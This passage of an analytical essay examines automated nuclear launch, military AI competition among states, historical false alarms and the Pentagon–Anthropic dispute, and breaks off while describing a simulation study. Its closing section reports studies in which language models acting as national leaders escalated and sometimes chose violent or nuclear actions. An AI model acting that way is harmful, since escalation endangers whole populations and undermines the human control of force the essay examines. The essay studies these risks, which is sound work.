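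In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) argued that presidents had not lost much time to respond to an attack. A hypersonic glide vehicle is launched on a ballistic missile but travels more slowly than one over long distances, so leaders would have longer to react, though they would know less about where it would land. Cruise missiles fired from submarines could threaten Washington, but they could do so in the Cold War too. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues instead that glide vehicles evade sensors and cut the time for a decision to less than ten minutes. O'Brien is probably right where satellites can detect the launch, but countries that rely on ground radar have more to fear from glide vehicles.

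O'Brien also pointed out that an enemy would feed the system false data before a war and cut off its sources of information once the war began. He suggested cheaper ways to guarantee retaliation, such as mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, and "letters of last resort", sealed instructions that a submarine's captain opens if the government has been destroyed.

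In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) replied that critics demanded perfection from AI but not from people, who make mistakes under stress. He expected AI's limitations to shrink, and they have. He also warned that competition with Russia and China might force the United States to adopt technology that its leaders were sure they would never use.

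Horowitz points out that a country sure its submarines would survive an attack can wait before responding, and better software doesn't change that. Lowther and McGiffin object that riding out an attack means accepting many American deaths. But an automatic launch would not stop the missiles already on their way. At best, it would save American missiles from destruction and hit weapons the enemy had not yet fired.

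### A threat that nobody can call back

Nuclear threats against a nuclear-armed state are hard to believe, because carrying one out would invite devastating retaliation. Schelling argued that a threat can become more credible if the person making it gives up some control. For example, if two drivers are speeding towards each other in a game of Chicken and one visibly throws his steering wheel out of the car, the other has to swerve. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) apply this argument to automated launch in *Delegating Destruction*. A computer will carry out a suicidal launch that a leader might balk at ordering, unless someone has programmed it not to.

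The threat can work even if the rival doubts that the machine exists. Suppose, using invented numbers, that NATO governments think a nuclear strike would be 20 times as bad for them as abandoning an ally. They will then give way if they put the chance of a strike above 5 per cent. If they think there is a 2 per cent chance that a Russian president would carry out the threat personally, and a 90 per cent chance that a working machine would, they will give way if they see even a 3.5 per cent chance that the machine is switched on. A leader might therefore be tempted to bluff about having one.

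Rivals have reason to doubt a state's claim that a machine can launch its nuclear weapons, because they know that bluffing is tempting. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, note that no state is likely to share the system's source code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. A leader could stake his reputation on a public announcement or demonstrate the system, and foreign spies might find evidence of their own. Schwartz and Horowitz think rivals would more readily believe an autocrat who is known to distrust his army.

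With an off switch, the threat would be hardly more credible than one the leader made himself, because the rival could expect him to turn the machine off at the last moment. But without a switch, he would have no way to correct an error. A machine with a 1 per cent chance of firing by mistake each week would have nearly a 10 per cent chance of doing so during a ten-week crisis. The risk of an accidental launch wouldn't necessarily make the rival obey, because the machine might misfire whether or not anyone crossed the line. But it would give the rival a reason to end the crisis quickly, either by giving way or by attacking the machine.

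The Soviet Union did not use Perimeter for coercion. It kept the system so quiet that UPI's *U.S. unaware of Soviet 'doomsday machine'* (2009) could report it as a revelation, although Lowther and McGiffin say Washington did learn of it and signalled that it would not target the Soviet leadership directly. In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to the Dead Hand in an online post, and President Trump responded by announcing he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions. Medvedev's remark didn't make Trump more accommodating, but it is weak evidence of how a serious threat would work, because he hadn't claimed that anyone had switched the system on.

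### The Estonia experiment

Schwartz and Horowitz had no real case to study, so they ran survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, AI would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and US intelligence had confirmed the order, and in the automated version the system was on.

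The researchers surveyed two groups of citizens and one group of members of parliament (MPs). The table shows how their answers to the automated threat differed from their answers to the human-controlled one.

| | 800 citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
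| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant difference | 9 points lower |
| Expected chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first survey, 20 per cent of citizens strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, against 10.9 per cent when Putin kept control. Between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing it. The second survey left out the sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, which may be why the effect on support became too uncertain to support a conclusion. In their August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz report that the public's expectation of nuclear use rose by over 13 points. They mention a sample of over 1,000 citizens, so the figure may differ from 12.3 because it comes from the second survey.

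The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent whichever version they read, yet they were less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or that they thought retreat would be easier to explain to voters. Either could be right, but neither is quite Schelling's mechanism, in which giving up control works by making the threat more believable. The result is also fragile, because the nine-point difference amounts to ten or eleven people in a sample of 117, and the average answer moved by only about 0.18 on the full seven-point scale.

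Hypothetical answers can show which way a feature of a threat shifts opinion when everything else stays the same. They are much weaker evidence of what a cabinet would do while consulting allies, with its own nuclear weapons on alert. The scenario also removes the main obstacle to an automated threat by telling respondents that the system is real and running. In an actual crisis, governments would argue about whether it was.

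The surveys of citizens still matter, because voters can influence leaders. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment with British parliamentarians and British and US government employees. Public support made them more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a state that had none. However, this question was also hypothetical, and the experiment tested the effect of public support for using nuclear weapons, not public fear of them.

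### Would leaders give up the decision?

AI Frontiers argues that no leader would hand over the most important decision of their life, and that autocrats are the least likely to. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, has the authority to order a launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI projects that the Chinese armed forces put out to tender found none that used AI for nuclear decisions. In a democracy, even proposing the idea could end a career, since only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time".

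A leader who is alive and able to give orders seems unlikely to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, so a state is unlikely to use automated launch to coerce others. To coerce NATO this way, Putin would have to watch while a machine decided whether to start a nuclear war over a single NATO aircraft. The tender documents are weaker evidence, because a government would probably not advertise its most secret project.

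The argument is also weaker against a system that takes over only after the leader's death, because it leaves his power intact while he lives. Such a system might even protect his power if, like the ruler Long imagined, he trusts no deputy with the authority to launch. But he would still have to trust the engineers who write the software and the officers who guard and maintain it.

The Soviet case is the best available test, because an authoritarian government that feared a strike on its leaders had a design for automatic launch and rejected it. It had the option of leaving the decision to officers it trusted in a bunker. A ruler with few weapons, poor communications and nobody he trusted might choose automatic launch. He would probably still keep the system switched off until a crisis, when there would be no time to test it.

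## Are nuclear-armed states in fact racing to automate?

No government is known to have let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. But many are automating other military work, and American officials often call this a race. A race would mean that states are acquiring automated systems unusually fast, largely because a rival is doing the same.

The war between Russia and Ukraine fits that description best, though Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. American drone programmes are growing very fast, but for several reasons. In nuclear warning and command, governments are replacing old equipment and adding software, and there is little public evidence that a rival's automation is the cause.

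### Scharre's case against the term

The defence analyst Paul Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that there was no AI arms race. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as abnormal growth in military spending by two or more countries at once, caused by their rivalry rather than domestic politics. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. Growth in an arms race was above 10 per cent and could reach 20 to 25 per cent.

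Scharre thought the United States and China might meet Wallace's other conditions, roughly comparable power and closely connected defence policies, but that spending on military AI was far too small to qualify. Bloomberg Government had found about $5 billion of AI research and development in the US defence budget for 2020, or roughly 0.7 per cent of the total. Scharre also objected that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* adds that the leading AI companies pursue profit and don't build weapons, and that the many measures of who is ahead give mixed results.

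The spending figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a small share of a budget can still be growing fast. If spending on military AI started at 0.7 per cent of a flat budget and grew by 25 per cent a year, the top of Wallace's range, it would be only about 6.5 per cent of the budget after ten years. Scharre could reply that Wallace was measuring total military spending, and that a race in one small category doesn't strain a country the way the naval race before 1914 did.

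Spending is also a poor measure of how much authority machines have. A government could change a few lines of code and a procedure, at almost no cost, to let software raise an alarm without confirmation from a second sensor. It could also spend billions on drones that people steer by remote control.

Scharre still saw a danger in the competition. He described a possible "arms race in speed", an idea from biology, where predators and prey can both get faster without either gaining an advantage. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, had asked what the United States would do if its competitors' machines made decisions faster than its people could, even if the decisions were bad. Work's question is close to the claim that competition drives automation, so Scharre's argument against the term "arms race" does not rule that claim out. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre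 still rejected the term, putting AI at roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget. He preferred "adoption competition", a contest over which armed forces can make good use of the technology.

### The United States: drones and AI

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for 2027, 42 per cent more than in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). About $75 billion of that was for drones and defences against them. Task & Purpose reported that the budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that tests and buys drones, would rise from $225.9 million to $53.6 billion, about 237 times as much.

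The comparison exaggerates the growth because the new figure combines drone spending from across the armed forces, and the office would have up to five years to spend the money. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) gives a breakdown.

| Purpose | Request for 2027 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buying uncrewed systems | $16.9 billion | 32% |
| Defences against them | $14.4 billion | 27% |
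| Supplying forces under attack | $13.5 billion | 25% |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion | 8% |
| Institutional systems and personnel | $4.3 billion | 8% |

Only the $4.5 billion is clearly for autonomy. The true share is probably higher, because some of the drones will carry software that picks out targets or steers without a pilot. Still, most of the request can't count as spending on automated decisions.

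Congress may provide far less than the full amount. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that $350 billion of the $1.5 trillion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. McDougall (2026) writes in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* that the Democrats' gains in the November elections have probably ruled out reconciliation, and the presumed next chair of the House Armed Services Committee has talked about a cap of $1 trillion. The table compares the possible totals with the 2026 budget, without adjusting for inflation.

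| Total for 2027 | Change from 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| $1.5 trillion (full request) | 42% higher |
| $1.15 trillion (without reconciliation) | about 9% higher |
| $1 trillion (cap under discussion) | about 5% lower |

Only the full request clearly passes Wallace's test, but drones are likely to get far more money whatever the total. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* proposed an extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare office. That is a small part of the request but 13 times the office's 2026 budget.

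The stated reasons for this spending are mixed. When Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, he cited the lessons of Ukraine and the need to buy and adapt equipment faster. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), which reports the announcement, mentions no rival's programme. The command is due to start operating by 1 October 2027, and a command of this kind needs approval from Congress. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a mission that includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more to stop a weapon than the weapon costs.

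Rivalry with China is easier to see in the office's history. The office absorbed Replicator, a programme started in 2023 to buy thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* also names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as the reason for the bill's spending. But US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, wants drones from the same office to fight drug trafficking, and would presumably want them even if China had none.

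The Pentagon's AI strategy contains the clearest official statement that competition justifies taking more risk (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth, who heads what the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed it on 9 January 2026. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, so "speed wins". He also wrote that the department had to accept that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what its users intend.

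Several of Hegseth's orders follow from that judgment. AI suppliers must be able to deliver their newest models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid use, and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. One of the seven leading projects is to develop AI agents for planning and managing battles, including the steps of an attack.

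This supports the argument that a race leads governments to test less, though it doesn't prove that any unit has skipped a test. During the missile gap, Washington thought it was behind, whereas Hegseth wrote that the United States already led its adversaries and had to build on that lead. He named no rival state, and the public text gives AI no nuclear mission, although it refers to classified annexes.

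### The United States: nuclear warning and command

Admiral Richard Correll, who commands US nuclear forces, has said that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly for sensing, planning and command would gain a "profound, possibly existential advantage". In the same remarks, quoted in GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he said AI should preserve human judgment and reduce the risk of miscalculation. Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that Correll also described the Pentagon as replacing its nuclear missiles, submarines and bombers, modernising nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and integrating AI and autonomous systems.

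Correll's list doesn't show that the AI is going into nuclear warning or launch orders. Much of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) needs replacing whatever China does, and new equipment usually comes with more software.

The Air Force's plan to use AI in maintaining its Minuteman III missiles is better documented and has little to do with speed. Maintenance data for the missiles sit in about 60 disconnected systems, and the missiles may have to stay in service until they are 66 or even 80 years old. According to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI*, the service wants a single AI interface to manage the data. The United States keeps these missiles partly because of a rival's arsenal, but the Air Force wants the software because the missiles are old.

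Correll told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were undermining the global balance of power, and that AI was changing the character of war (The Washington Times, 2026). He was addressing legislators who oversee his forces, so the statement shows what he thinks will persuade Congress as well as what he believes.

### China

The American estimates of its satellites' alert times suggest that China's nuclear warning system has become faster. In October 2019 President Putin said Russia was helping China to build a missile-warning system. The Pentagon thinks China is moving towards "early warning counterstrike", its term for a posture similar to launch on warning. None of this requires AI, and the study of 9,000 Chinese military AI tenders found no project for nuclear decisions. The idea that China is bringing AI into its nuclear command is therefore an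 inference from its general enthusiasm for the technology.

China's enthusiasm for military AI is well documented in its conventional forces. Chinese strategists expect warfare to become "intelligentised", meaning that AI will be built into sensing, command and weapons, much as computer networks were in the previous generation of forces. In a 2019 defence white paper, the government wrote that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. The Communist Party's 2022 congress called for faster development of uncrewed, intelligent combat capabilities, and in September 2025 the military paraded combat drones, large underwater drones and four-legged robots through Beijing. These statements and displays show what the leadership values, but not how well the equipment works or how much autonomy commanders give it.

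Some Chinese scholars have written about a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions. Scharre notes that American writers call a similar idea "hyperwar". Strategists on each side can read the other's predictions, so both militaries may be preparing for a kind of war that neither has fought.

The 2019 white paper is also evidence that China is responding to a rival. It accused the United States of intensifying competition among major powers, and warned that the Chinese army was still far behind the world's leading militaries and risked technological surprise. This resembles the American fear of falling behind, but China also had other reasons to automate, since its armed forces had decades-old equipment to replace and its party leadership promotes AI throughout the economy.

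Evidence from military spending is inconclusive. China's announced defence budget grew by 7.2 per cent in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, a rate above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold for an arms race. The official figures leave out some military spending and don't show AI spending separately.

### Russia

Russia has the longest record of automation in nuclear command because of Perimeter. Russia has also replaced its Soviet-era warning satellites, which had all stopped working by the end of 2014. It would have needed new ones even without an arms race, and there is no public information on how much their software does without human input.

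Russia's Poseidon nuclear torpedo has no crew and is designed to travel long distances underwater, where radio signals barely reach. It therefore probably has to navigate by itself for much of its journey, though this doesn't imply that the decision to launch it would be automated. When Putin presented Poseidon and several other new weapons in March 2018, he described them as an answer to American missile defences and to the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Poseidon is thus a highly automated weapon built in response to a rival nuclear power, but Russia was responding to American interceptors rather than American AI, and automation was a means of getting past them.

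The war in Ukraine has pushed Russia to automate its conventional forces much more strongly than competition with the United States has. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so both have built drones that can follow a target on their own for the last part of the flight. If one side improves its jamming, the other has an immediate reason to automate more. Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems in 2024, and in June 2025 Putin said that Russia was creating one too.

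The same war makes Wallace's test hard to apply. SIPRI estimated that Russia's military spending grew by 38 per cent in 2024, far above his threshold, but most countries spend heavily during a major war. Putin did tell students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but since 2022 the more pressing reason to automate has been that drones without automation lose contact with their pilots.

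### The other six

North Korea comes closest to an official promise of automatic nuclear use. A law passed in September 2022 says that if an attack endangers the command system of its nuclear forces, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" according to a plan decided in advance. This could mean a machine or officers with standing orders, but officers are far more likely given what is known about the country's technology. North Korean state media reported in 2025 that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones equipped with AI.

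India and Pakistan both used large numbers of drones in their four-day conflict in May 2025, and each has reason to study the other's drones. India's defence ministry set up an AI agency in 2019 with a budget of about a billion rupees a year (around $14 million at the time), which is too small to suggest a race. Neither government has disclosed using AI in its nuclear command. Pakistan has less territory in which to hide its weapons and less time to react than the United States, but no public evidence yet supports Horowitz's prediction that it might be tempted to automate.

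Israel, which doesn't acknowledge having nuclear weapons, used AI in Gaza to produce lists of possible targets much faster than analysts could. Its opponent there was an armed group without nuclear weapons or comparable technology, so this is rapid automation without an arms race. Britain promised in 2025 to spend more than £1 billion on a network linking sensors to weapons, and France created a defence AI agency in 2024. Both governments cite Russia and lessons from the war in Ukraine, but their published plans concern conventional forces.

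### Rivals as a reason and as an argument

Officials cite rivals so often that competition must be part of the explanation, but citing a rival can also help win an argument about something else. An article in Lawfare quotes Vice President Vance's warning that pausing AI for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI, and Senator Ted Cruz's argument that the United States should beat China by innovating, not by burdening developers with rules. Both men were arguing about domestic regulation. People who want money for AI also benefit when the threat seems large, as the US Air Force did during the missile gap.

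Industry is also involved in US military planning. When Hegseth announced the new command, he started a project to identify the technologies the military will need in future wars. Its directors include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, whose company, Anduril, makes autonomous weapons. Their expertise is relevant, but companies that expect to sell such systems have an incentive to conclude that the military needs more of them.

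Cost and casualties are also reasons to automate. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Task & Purpose that Iran had used $100,000 drones to destroy radars worth millions, and that a drone holding a front-line position spares a soldier from doing so. An army would want both advantages against almost any opponent.

Military programmes can rush testing even without a foreign rival. Scharre describes how the programme for the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem because of schedule pressure. The problem later contributed to a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. If AI programmes rush testing in the same way, the reason might be a race with China, but it might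 also be a funding deadline.

These motives can also reinforce one another. Ageing equipment creates a need for new systems, suppliers offer AI, and a rival makes funding easier to get. It may be more useful to ask what would stop if the rival stopped than to ask which motive is the real one. The maintenance software for Minuteman and the drones for Southern Command would probably go ahead, but the drones for the Pacific and the order to accept imperfect alignment would be much harder to justify.

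Some experimental evidence suggests that a rival's weapons can change public opinion. In a 2013 survey, the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that most Americans, including most military personnel, opposed fully autonomous weapons. Horowitz then repeated a version of her question in survey experiments that varied the circumstances. Americans became more willing to develop the weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. They also became more willing to use the weapons when doing so would protect US forces, a finding he later described in a lecture covered in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

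Carpenter criticised Horowitz's study in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), and Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016). They disagreed partly about law, since campaigners had argued that autonomous weapons are illegal because they offend the public conscience. Random assignment makes Horowitz's evidence that competition raises support fairly convincing for the people he asked. But they were members of the public answering hypothetical questions about non-nuclear weapons a decade ago. Support also rose when the weapons protected soldiers, even without a competitor.

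### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The AI strategy brought the Pentagon into conflict with one of its suppliers. Hegseth wrote that the department must use models free from company policies that might limit lawful military applications. He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that the most advanced AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass surveillance with AI threatened basic liberties. The government refused any restrictions, arguing that the law rather than a contractor should set the limits on military use. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

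The courts have divided over this. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

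Competition with other states played a part in this dispute, because Hegseth set the contract terms in the same document in which he called military AI a race and accepted imperfect alignment in exchange for speed. But competition may not be the main cause. Any army would worry about a supplier that could refuse or alter a service during a war, even if no rival had AI. And if the California court was right, the government was partly punishing a critic, which has nothing to do with keeping up with China.

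The dispute was about conventional weapons and surveillance, but the contract terms are broader. A company that accepts "any lawful use" gives up its power to keep its models out of nuclear planning, so any limit would have to come from the law or the government itself. Suppliers also face competitive pressure to accept these terms, because a company that refuses may lose the work to one that agrees.

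## What happens when automated systems meet in a crisis?

Warning systems have been producing alarms of nuclear attack for more than 60 years, and every alarm has been false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified US documents, mentions one from 1960, when a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon. Officers quickly recognised that error, but the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 were harder to dismiss.

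### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian warning centre, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. Eight minutes later NORAD concluded that an attack was under way, according to a later National Security Archive release. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war, but the president was not aboard.

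The missiles on NORAD's screens came from software that simulated a Soviet attack to test its computers. The simulation had somehow got into the live warning display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the US bomber and missile forces, but all of them were repeating one computer's mistake. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that officers cancelled the alert because the radars and satellites, which were independent of that computer, showed no sign of an attack.

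On 3 June 1980 the screens showed two missiles launched from submarines, and then 200. NORAD's routine messages reported "000" missiles, but a faulty 46-cent chip had changed some zeros to twos. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the sensors had detected nothing. The error came back three days later, while NORAD was looking for its cause.

One of these alarms nearly reached the president. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was told by telephone at 3 a.m. that 2,200 missiles were on their way. He was about a minute from calling Carter when he heard that other warning systems had detected no launches. The Archive's 2012 account dates the call to 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980 in a version of *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* that he updated after more documents came out.

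In September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system mistook sunlight reflecting off the tops of clouds for missile launches, and Stanislav Petrov reported the alarm as false. Moscow had rushed the system into service only months earlier because it feared falling behind in the arms race, according to the World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war*. This is a real case of a state cutting corners on safety to keep up with a rival, as the model in *Racing to the Precipice* predicts.

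The screen showed five missiles and listed the warning's reliability as high. Petrov doubted the warning because technicians couldn't find the missiles on radar, and because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five. The second reason would not have applied in 1979, when the simulated attack was as large as a real one might have been.

Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, assured Carter in 1980 that because people interpreted the data, there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". The political scientist Scott Sagan thought this was too optimistic, because officers might have reacted differently if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if relations had been worse. Tests were common enough for such a coincidence. In Brown (1980), *False Missile Alerts*, he told Carter that duty officers quickly dismissed most Soviet test launches,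 but that a few could lead the bomber force to alert its crews.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that officers were sceptical from the start in 1979 because tension was low. Petrov was sceptical in 1983 even though tension was high. His case shows that fear doesn't always overcome doubt, but one officer's judgment in a single incident is not much to rely on.

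The two countries' warning systems could also have triggered each other. Reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers who saw American forces going on alert might put their own forces on alert, starting a chain reaction. One official would say only that he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as America's. That chain reaction never happened, but computers that trade shares have set off one of their own.

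### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010 a trader used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows an index of US shares. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. If trading rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, its sales would rise from 900 a minute to 9,000.

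The rule makes sense if heavy trading means plenty of buyers, but programs that pass the same contracts back and forth also add to the volume. During the worst half-hour, trading in E-minis was ten times its average level, according to the futures industry association FIA. More trading made the program sell faster. The price fell 5 per cent in about four and a half minutes.

An automatic rule at the exchange, rather than a person, stopped the fall. It paused trading in E-minis for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m., after which buyers returned and prices stabilised, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. After the crash, exchanges also had to halt trading in an individual share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

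Each trading program followed its instructions, but the trouble came from how they reacted to one another, so testing each one alone might not have revealed it. The same could happen if two armies' drones or air defences react to each other faster than people can follow. The exchange could pause trading for everyone at once, but no authority can pause two armies. A commander could program his own drones to pause, but the enemy's might keep firing. A destroyed radar also can't recover the way share prices can.

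The comparison makes most fighting seem faster than it is. Drones and missiles take minutes or hours to reach their targets, and armies run out of them. The comparison fits cyber attacks and air defence better, where software may have only seconds to respond.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks but raises a false alarm once in 1,000 days. Over a million days, the system would detect an average of 9.9 out of about ten attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real, even though it almost never misses an attack.

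The table shows how that figure changes if software makes false alarms ten times rarer, and if a crisis raises the daily chance of attack to 1 in 100.

| Chance that an alarm is real | One false alarm in 1,000 days | One false alarm in 10,000 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary day (attack chance 1 in 100,000) | 1% | 9% |
| Crisis (attack chance 1 in 100) | 91% | 99% |

On an ordinary day, ten out of eleven alarms are false even with the better system. Detecting 99.9 per cent of attacks instead of 99 per cent would barely change these figures, so AI could make warnings more trustworthy mainly by preventing false alarms.

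If false alarms became ten times rarer, the chance of at least one during a 30-day crisis would fall from about 3 per cent to 0.3 per cent, and fewer leaders would have to decide whether to believe one. However, people who seldom see false alarms may find it harder to disbelieve the next one. The danger would increase if leaders became more than ten times as likely to launch because of a false alarm.

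The same alarm from the same equipment is more likely to be real in a crisis, because an attack is already more likely. If an attack becomes 1,000 times as likely, the chance that an alarm is real can rise from 1 to 91 per cent. But leaders have to estimate the likelihood of an attack themselves. If they put the daily chance at 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 10,000, they will think an alarm is 91 per cent likely to be real when the true figure is 9 per cent. Better sensors can't correct leaders' mistaken beliefs about what the other side intends.

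The false alarm rate in the example is lower than the rate in 1979 and 1980. The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War* counted 148 conferences about possible attacks between January 1979 and June 1980, or about two a week. Five alarms led to a more serious stage, called a threat assessment conference, or about one every 110 days. If the example used that rate, an alarm at this stage would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of being real on an ordinary day and roughly an even chance in a crisis.

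A second, independent sensor can help as much as better software. Suppose a radar would confirm 99 per cent of real attacks but 1 per cent of false satellite alarms. Over the million ordinary days in the first example, about ten real alarms and ten false ones would pass both checks, so a confirmed alarm would have a 50 per cent chance of being real instead of 1 per cent. A state loses all of that improvement if it skips the radar check to gain decision time, and much of it if both sensors send their data through the same faulty computer.

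### Which errors could AI have caught?

Software trained to recognize missile exhaust might well have rejected the sunlight that triggered the 1983 false alarm. The 1980 error needed a much simpler fix. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, expected that checking outgoing messages for errors would prevent a repeat.

The 1979 simulation would have been a harder test for software that compares incoming data with the pattern of an attack. It was designed to resemble a Soviet attack, so the software might have classified it as genuine. Keeping test data out of the live system was a more reliable fix. A 1985 GAO review found that false events continued even after NORAD had made these and other repairs.

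People sometimes misinterpret accurate sensor data. On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a large weather rocket launched off the coast of Norway, which looked like the start of an American attack. According to Kimball, President Yeltsin said the launch led him to activate his mobile nuclear command system. Software that was better at recognising rockets would still have reported a rocket, but the Russians needed to know what it was for.

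According to Agahi, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which adapts commercial technology for the armed forces, has announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data. The software could find connections that analysts miss. But if officers see only the combined result, an error in the software could mislead all of them, as one computer's error did in 1979. That risk would be lower if they could still check what each sensor had detected.

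### RAND's wargame

These false alarms involved machines that only reported attacks. RAND ran a wargame to find out what might happen when machines also act, and described it in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the game, AI and autonomous weapons took part in a conventional conflict, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

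Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to show resolve. This is a milder version of Schelling's idea of giving up control to make a threat more believable. This tactic could be dangerous in a real crisis because a rival may not be able to see a machine's setting, or may mistake the change for preparation to attack. RAND's researchers expected machines to be worse than people at understanding a rival's signals, especially signals that the rival wants to de-escalate.

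The researchers also concluded that crewed forces might deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. If so, an army has a reason to automate less where it aims to deter an attack. The study was exploratory and drew on one wargame, so it identifies ways a crisis could go wrong but can't show how likely they are.

### Language models as national leaders

Since 2024, researchers have also tested how language models behave when they act as leaders or advisers. In an early study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of invented nations. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all the models escalated at first, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, though they chose peaceful ones more often. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between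 the United States and China and found the models more aggressive. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate simulation with three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

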